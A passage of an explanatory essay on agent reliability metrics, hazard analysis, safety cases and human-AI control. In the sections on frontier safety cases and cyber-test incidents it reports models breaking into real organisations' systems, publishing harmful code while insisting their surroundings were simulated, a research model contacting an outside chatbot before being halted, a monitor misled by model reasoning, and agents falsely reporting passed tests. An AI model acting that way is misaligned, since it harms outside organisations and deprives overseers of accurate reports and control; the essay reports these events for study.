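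Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can apply to agents yet, because people have not agreed on what counts as an agent's failure, an agent may meet requests that nobody foresaw, and its surroundings keep changing. Pan and colleagues think the established methods will work once companies keep the right records. Which view is right seems to depend on the product. An agent that only processes airline refunds has a fairly clear function and operating envelope, whereas a general assistant with access to the web does not.

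Instead of estimating R(t), Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness measures how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or a user phrases the request differently.
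- Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety measures how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the breach could do.

They compute consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and average it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, the minimum. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, as does one that always succeeds.

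This is deliberate, because the measure separates consistency from ability. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of all runs. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task. It scores 0.04, and its owner cannot predict which runs will fail. The score means little without the agent's accuracy. This is also true of robustness, since an agent that succeeds at 10% of tasks both before and after the rephrasing gets the maximum score.

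For many purposes, a buyer would rather know how likely an agent is to succeed on every run than on at least one. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, but an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs. Benchmarks that allow several attempts report the second kind of figure. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent needs to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

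The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the worst. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation, such as deleting a database, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, though a company would care a great deal about the difference. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has the same weakness because it is also an average. It should therefore be read alongside how often each level of severity occurs.

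The weights are debatable too. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10 and is instructed to rate exposure of personal data between 6 and 8. The scoring treats ratings up to 8 as medium at most, so leaking a customer's details counts half as much as destroying data.

### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues first released their study in February 2026 and later added newer models. The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which other models have since overtaken.

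The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded the tasks, changed data formats and gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

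Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had managed on another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to tackle a task.

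Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the request caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search. This weakness is odd from an engineering standpoint, since customers routinely reword requests.

Newer models' confidence estimates matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. The estimates improved less at distinguishing the tasks a model would fail from those it would complete, and on GAIA some of the newest models got worse at this. A correct average is of little use to a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a human if every case has the same 70% confidence. Recent models also broke fewer rules in τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

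The results come from a small number of tasks and runs. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. When they scored the agents on the full set, the agents looked less accurate and more overconfident, because confident, correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is mistaken. The researchers also ran each task only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0 for consistency, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average by chance. They used a single software setup for each benchmark, so other setups might give different results.

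### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures, though for single questions instead of agent tasks. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

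The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table gives results for some of the 18 models. Its last column shows what the single-try accuracy would imply if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
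| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models do much better than they would if their errors were random, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries at each question instead of one, so when it gets a question wrong it nearly always gets it wrong again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model missed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeated testing can expose an error that happens every time, but a user who asks again will get the same wrong answer.

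A small difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in reliability. In Kelly's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right. Some people argue that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Kelly's figures give this argument some support, since the models that did best on a single try mostly did best on the stricter measure too. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument is true only of a model that never makes mistakes.

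Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a buyer who needs an AI system to read forms or inspect photographs.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. These percentages are therefore not failure rates for everyday use. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, but they weren't tested on repeated attempts at the same question or on the variants.

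The scores also depend on the definition of failure. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, reasoning that the questions are harmless. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure by about 4 points. If a test included questions that a model could not answer safely, refusing some of them would be reliable behaviour.

### Whether the function was worth performing

All these measures take the intended function as given. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and realistic about its own abilities while pursuing goals its user never wanted. The owner's goals can also be bad, which was Metzinger's worry about robust AI.

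Suppose an employer asks for a program that ranks applicants by how closely they resemble its present staff. The program might always give the same application the same rank, handle any layout, and complete 3 million trials without a failure. If an applicant were turned down because nobody like her works there, that would not count as a failure, since the program did what the employer specified. To object to her rejection, someone would have to challenge the employer's choice of function.

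## Safety: finding hazards and arguing that risk is acceptable

A reliable system can still hurt people. Imagine a hospital that uses an AI agent to draft medicine orders and instructs it to always propose the standard adult dose. The agent never crashes and always gives the same answer for the same patient. But a standard dose can build up to a toxic level in someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, so the agent consistently proposes a dose that can harm such patients. Another hospital's agent could be very unreliable but harm nobody if it fails on every second attempt and displays an error message, after which a doctor writes the order by hand.

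Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, including when the system fails. It depends on the system's surroundings. If the hospital with the faulty agent had cut its medical staff because it expected the agent to do their work, each breakdown could leave a patient without medicine.

Engineers can bring reliability and safety closer together by counting harm as a failure, much as Pan and colleagues do with unauthorised actions. The agent that proposes standard doses would then fail whenever a dose was toxic. But engineers have to foresee a harm before they can count it, so they use hazard analysis to identify possible harms.

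*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a drug that is toxic in large amounts. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as giving a patient ten times the right dose. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, and reduce its risk if they can't. The hospital could bar the agent from drafting orders for the most dangerous drugs. For the others, it could make an overdose less likely by having a pharmacist check each order, and less harmful by keeping antidotes on the ward. Engineers call the remaining risk the residual risk.

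### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many modern accidents happen without any part breaking. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the spacecraft's legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its programmers intended, and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface, so the spacecraft crashed.

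One could call this a design fault, since nobody had told the programmers to ignore early signals, but testing the legs alone or checking the software against its written requirements would not have revealed it. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that making each part more reliable does not guarantee it. She treats accidents as failures of control, which includes rules, supervision and training as well as machinery.

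### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the older of two widely used methods, dates from the US military of the late 1940s. Engineers start by listing a system's parts and the ways each could fail. For each failure, they record the likely causes, the effect on the rest of the system, how someone would notice it, and what could prevent or limit it. Many teams then rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore receive the same score, a weakness shared by the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues.

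An AI agent can fail in ways that a list of parts would miss. Pan and colleagues therefore sort failures into four levels:

- A technical component fails, for instance when a model makes a wrong prediction or a database does not respond.
- The operational loop fails. An agent works in a cycle of gathering information, planning and acting, and it may skip a check, rely on old information or keep retrying when it should stop.
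- The agent's conduct fails when its actions go beyond what it has permission to do, or violate requirements such as honesty and privacy.
- The network or its governance fails, for instance when several agents repeat one another's mistakes or nobody is responsible for supervising them.

A single incident can involve all four levels. The table applies them to the hospital agent, which reads a patient's record and drafts an order for a doctor to approve. A pharmacy then supplies the medicine and a nurse gives it.

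| Level | Possible failure | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The agent reads 0.5 mg as 5 mg | Tenfold overdose | Separate software rejects doses above a set limit |
| Operational loop | The allergy database does not respond, and the agent drafts the order anyway | Allergic reaction | The agent cannot complete a draft without an allergy result |
| Agentic conduct | The agent submits an order through a doctor's account | Nobody reviews the order | The agent's account can only create drafts |
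| Network and governance | A second agent checks the drafts but uses the same model | Both agents miss the same error | A pharmacist checks the order independently |

Each row leads to something the hospital can build or test, and the controls do not depend on the agent's good behaviour. For example, an account that cannot submit orders is a stronger control than an instruction never to submit them. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software.

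### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could allow it. It has four steps.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. (In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system, which differs slightly from the definition above.) For the hospital, the loss is injury or death of a patient. One hazard is that a patient receives an unsafe combination of medicines, and another is that a patient goes without a medicine they need.
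2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. Managers set rules for doctors, doctors approve or reject the agent's drafts, and approved orders direct the pharmacy and nurses. Test results and nurses' notes return through the patient's record.
3. They examine each control action, such as drafting or approving an order, and consider four ways it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action when it is necessary, or take it when it is dangerous. The action might come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If it continues over time, it might stop too soon or last too long.
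4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. A person or program might have a false picture of the situation, might have the right picture and still decide badly, or might give a correct instruction that nobody carries out.

Suppose a patient needs to change from one blood thinner to another. The agent correctly drafts one order to stop the old drug and another to start the new one. The hospital's software sends each order to the team responsible for that drug. The ward doctor approves the new drug at six in the evening, but the specialist who prescribed the old one doesn't see the stop order until the next morning. Overnight, a nurse follows the record and gives the patient both drugs, which together can cause severe bleeding.

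An analyst using STPA should find this case in the third step, when she considers what would happen if the order to stop the old drug took effect too late. In the fourth step, she would trace the delay to the separate approvals and notice that nothing shows the ward doctor that the old order is still active. The hospital could then make the two orders take effect together or not at all.

### What each method finds

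An analyst using FMEA quickly finds the misread decimal point, because misreading a number is an obvious way for a model to fail. She could easily miss the double dose of blood thinners, since the agent, the software, both doctors and the nurse all do their jobs. Pan and colleagues' fourth level makes this less likely by directing her attention to how work passes between agents. But she would still have to think of the delayed approval herself, whereas STPA requires her to consider the timing of every order.

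An analyst using STPA will still miss the problem if they leave the specialist out of the diagram. STPA also does not estimate how often a hazardous event will happen, so it cannot show how large the remaining risk is. FMEA lists failures separately, which makes them easier to connect to test results and failure rates. A hospital has good reason to use both methods for an agent that can injure patients.

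### Safety cases

Hazard analysis produces a list of problems and controls, but someone still has to decide whether the result is safe enough. In many industries, developers use a safety case to argue that it is. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the practice spread to aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

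A short case for the hospital agent might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: On adult wards, medicine orders cause serious harm no more often when the agent drafts them than when doctors write them unaided. This applies to the current version of the agent, and only if a doctor approves every order.
- Argument: The hazard analysis found three main ways for the agent to cause serious harm, which are excessive doses, orders that nobody reviews, and mismatched orders to stop and start drugs. The hospital has controlled each of them.
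- Evidence on doses: Pharmacists checked 30,000 of the agent's drafts and found no tenfold overdose. This supports a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Separate software also blocked all 2,000 overdoses that testers entered deliberately.
- Evidence on review: The agent's account has no permission to submit orders, and 500 attempts to make it do so failed.
- Evidence on changes of drug: In 1,000 simulated changes, the orders to stop and start drugs always took effect together.

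This case has two gaps. The claim compares the agent with unaided doctors, but none of the evidence measures how often doctors cause serious harm. The pharmacists' result covers only tenfold overdoses, although a threefold overdose can also kill. A reader can find both gaps in a few minutes because the case shows which evidence supports which claim, whereas finding them in a 200-page test report would be much harder.

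### Safety cases for the most advanced AI

Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. That November it published *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which sets out how to argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a particular kind of harm, such as a serious cyberattack. Such an argument holds only while the model lacks that ability, and in 2026 several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests.

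Buhl and colleagues described a procedure for using a safety case. Its author sends it to a "red team", which attacks the argument and either returns the case with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. Buhl and colleagues conceded that researchers did not yet know how to write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI, or even how to word the main claim.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. In the institute's template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that most of these cases concern only the decision to release a model. An aircraft's safety case depends on design decisions that engineers made years before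 the tests, as well as on the test results, and the owners keep it up to date until they retire the aircraft.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

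OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the process. Both the model and its safeguards are reviewed before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think training alone can yet make a model behave safely. Once staff use the model outside isolation, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters much more.

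The same document shows why timing matters in a hazard analysis. On 20 September a research model got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. In Leveson's terms, the feedback was prompt but the control action came too late. OpenAI now stops such a job automatically, and a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

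### Arguing toward a chosen conclusion

The people who write a model's safety case know that the company has spent heavily on the model and wants to release it, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and neglect evidence that it is not. Leveson made this objection to safety cases in general in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint within AI research, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than on building a case.

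Defenders of safety cases reply that developers will decide to release models whether or not they write down their reasons, and that a written argument gives others something to criticize. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point about both developers and outside reviewers. Feakins and colleagues add that a case based on hazard analysis from the start of development is harder to slant toward a desired conclusion than one written just before release.

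The strength of this reply depends on the reviewers. A red team that reports to the executive who set the release date has the same incentives as the author. Some researchers have proposed that a second team write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that using both would fail, and the second team would at least have the job of looking for evidence that the author has a motive to overlook.

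### When a test reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the internet connected, and neither company knew.

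The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded after a long attack that its target was real and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library while repeatedly stating that everything around it was simulated, and 15 real systems installed the code.

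In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It revised this view in September, after researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

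An FMEA of the test environment could have caught the open connection. If anyone had listed the barrier between the tests and the internet as a part, "the barrier is missing" would have been an obvious failure to consider, and checking the connection before each test would have been an easy control. Pan and colleagues' analysis, published after the incidents, includes an entry for failed containment during evaluations. But the two companies each believed the connection was closed, so they might well have left the barrier off the list.

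STPA would have had a better chance, because it would have required the analysts to include both companies in the control structure. They would then have had to ask how Anthropic knew that the tests were isolated, and would have found that it received no information confirming this. They would also have had to consider what each model believed about its surroundings and how that belief could be wrong. A model that has been told it has no internet access, but not which systems are off limits, could easily hold a false belief.

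Even a thorough STPA would have shown only that a model might ignore signs that its target was real. Finding out how likely this was required experiments. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic had not anticipated such behaviour in its tests before release. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it read the model's reasoning and treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

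The incidents happened in testing before release, so a safety case that covered only the decision to release these models would have missed them. Feakins and colleagues therefore seem right to demand a case that covers a system's whole life.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

British safety law requires organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a night pharmacist would cost a hospital £80,000 a year and prevent one serious injury every ten years, the hospital would pay £800,000 for each injury prevented. The injury estimate might come from hazard analysis and testing, but these methods cannot determine how much preventing an injury is worth or how large a disproportion counts as gross.

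The calculation stops being useful for the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite. The risk is then infinite too, however small the probability, so the figure is the same for a careful developer and a careless one. They suggest that the British principle eases this problem, but it is hard to see how, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm.

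The overall risk can also be acceptable when the risk to one group is not. Suppose that without the agent, harmful errors affect 90 of 9,000 patients with healthy kidneys and 20 of 1,000 patients with kidney disease. With the agent, the figures are 45 and 40. Total errors fall from 110 to 85, so the claim in the hospital's safety case could well be true, but the risk to patients with kidney disease doubles. Their doctors might reasonably refuse to use the agent while the hospital's managers reasonably want to keep it.

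Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users, developers and others affected should decide how much residual risk to tolerate. They also explain that, in practice, a risk's "owner", the person or organisation legally responsible for it, decides whether to accept it. For the agent this would probably be the hospital, although its patients bear the injuries. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, overseen by a committee of the board of the company's own foundation. The organisations that Claude broke into never had the chance to accept or refuse the risk of Anthropic's tests, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

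## Human control alongside automation: Shneiderman's design framework

The safety case for the hospital agent depended on a doctor approving every order. If the agent could order common medicines by itself, the doctor would save time but would seem to lose some control over what her patients receive. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that good design can often avoid this trade-off, though many engineers assume it is unavoidable. Shneiderman, the founding director of the University of Maryland's laboratory for human-computer interaction, uses "human-centred AI" to mean systems that extend people's abilities and keep them in control.

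### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
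6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and decides for itself whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The hospital agent works at level 5. It would be at level 6 if doctors had five minutes to object before it submitted each order automatically. Each step up the list shifts work and control from the person to the computer. The US Society of Automotive Engineers later adopted a similar scale for cars, from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

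Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected. In the same year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the hospital agent might collect test results without asking anyone but leave the choice of drug to the doctor. Shneiderman thinks even this version treats full automation as the goal. He admits that he repeated, in a textbook and other writing, the idea that designers must choose a point on a line between human control and automation.

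### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman's alternative has one axis for automation and another for human control, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycles, pianos and baking, where people enjoy mastering a skill | Phone cameras and well-designed lifts |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps and land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which must act before a person could |

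A phone camera shows how automation can increase human control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the screen shows a preview of the picture. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and can touch the screen to move the focus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of a person. She has more influence over the finished picture than a beginner with a fully manual camera.

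Shneiderman argues that designers should often, but not always, aim for both high human control and high automation. An airbag, for example, would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies his two axes but omits this qualification, treating high automation with low control as a problem in itself.

Shneiderman also marks danger zones at the extremes of automation and of human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shneiderman writes that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it.

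This example does not fit the diagram very well. MCAS automated one narrow task, so the plane was not at the extreme of automation. Judging from Shneiderman's description, the plane needed a backup for the sensor and pilots who knew what the software did. An engineer who took the diagram literally might remove some useful automation and leave both faults in place.

Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which Shneiderman regards as design failures. One remedy is an interlock, a device that blocks an action under dangerous conditions. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. On many jets, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows the plane is on the ground.

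### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman works through all four combinations for a machine that gives pain medicine to patients who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in hospice care.

- Low automation, low control: A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals, whether or not the patient needs it.
- High automation, low control: A machine varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
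- Low automation, high control: The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. An interlock then blocks further doses for typically 6 to 10 minutes, and also limits the total dose over a period of 1 to 4 hours.
- High automation, high control: The patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose a dose to suit the patient and the disease, and prevent overdoses. The patient can find out why the machine limits the medicine. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these machines, deal with faults and review the records.

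The lockout and the total limit prevent different kinds of overdose. Suppose each squeeze delivers 1 mg of morphine, the lockout lasts 6 minutes, and the patient may have at most 30 mg in 4 hours. The lockout stops a frightened patient from taking five doses in a minute. But a patient who squeezed every 6 minutes could still take 40 mg in 4 hours, so the total limit stops her after the 30th dose, just under 3 hours after the first. A hospital can safely give patients the trigger only because automation enforces these limits.

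The most automated design is harder to judge. The patient decides when to ask for medicine, but the software sets the dose. If it gives her half of what a squeeze used to deliver, she has lost some control over the dose, although she may have gained control over her pain if the doses are well chosen. Shneiderman says that existing patient-controlled devices are safe and effective when hospitals design and manage them well, but he offers no trial of this more automated version.

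### Six principles for interfaces

Shneiderman calls his design rules the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire. They build on "direct manipulation", a term used in Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the announcement of a talk he gave. In this style of interface, people act on objects they can see, for instance by dragging a file into a folder.

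An AI agent that writes software is a hard test for these rules because it may take hundreds of steps between one instruction and the next. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use such agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how well people can supervise agents. The table applies the six principles to a coding agent, and most of the difficulties in its last column come from these two papers.

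| Principle | What a coding agent could provide | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent interfaces in which users can form, express and revise their intent | A written plan that the developer can edit before work starts | Developers often do not know how much detail the agent needs |
| Continuous visual display of the relevant objects and actions | A list of open files, changes and commands | The agent produces information faster than anyone can read it |
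| Rapid, incremental and reversible actions | Small changes that the developer can undo | Nobody can unsend an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup |
| Informative feedback on each user action | After a correction, a revised plan that shows what will change | The agent may accept the correction and still go off course |
| Progress indicators | A list of finished and remaining steps | The agent may change its plan halfway through |
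| Completion reports | A list of changes, test results and unfinished work | Agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports |

The rule about reversible actions applies well to programming, since developers already keep old versions of their code. Progress and completion reports are less dependable if the agent writes them. A lift's floor display is informative because it is wrong only if the lift malfunctions, whereas a language model can write "all tests passed" without running any. An engineer could solve much of this problem by generating the report from the system's own record of commands, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against such records.

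### Whether people and AI do better together

Shneiderman claims that combining high human control with high automation will dramatically improve human performance. The largest body of relevant evidence comes from experiments that compare people working with AI to people working alone, and sometimes to AI working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reported the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that tests scored in different ways could be compared. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two analyses share almost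 no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Results compared with the better of people or AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

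AI therefore helps people, but on average an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to let the stronger of the two, person or AI, work alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that the problem was disappearing, but the 2026 result suggests that it was not.

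The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the same study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, human control will add less accuracy as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

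One exception is a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups combining medical professionals and AI models made the most accurate diagnoses, especially on complex, open-ended questions. But *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) describes such results as rare.

These experiments only partly test Shneiderman's claim. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received advice from an AI and made the final decision, which is closer to level 4 on the old scale than to a phone camera. Having people and AI handle different parts of the work is closer to what he recommends. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided some of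 the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. They warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its comparison with AI alone uses 171 results from studies that may not be typical. Neither analysis shows whether people kept or lost their skills, which matters because Shneiderman cares about mastery and responsibility as well as performance. The evidence supports his case for giving people AI, but gives much less support to his case for keeping people involved when AI could work alone.

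### Why human overseers miss errors

Many laws rely on a person who can overrule a computer to catch its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require.

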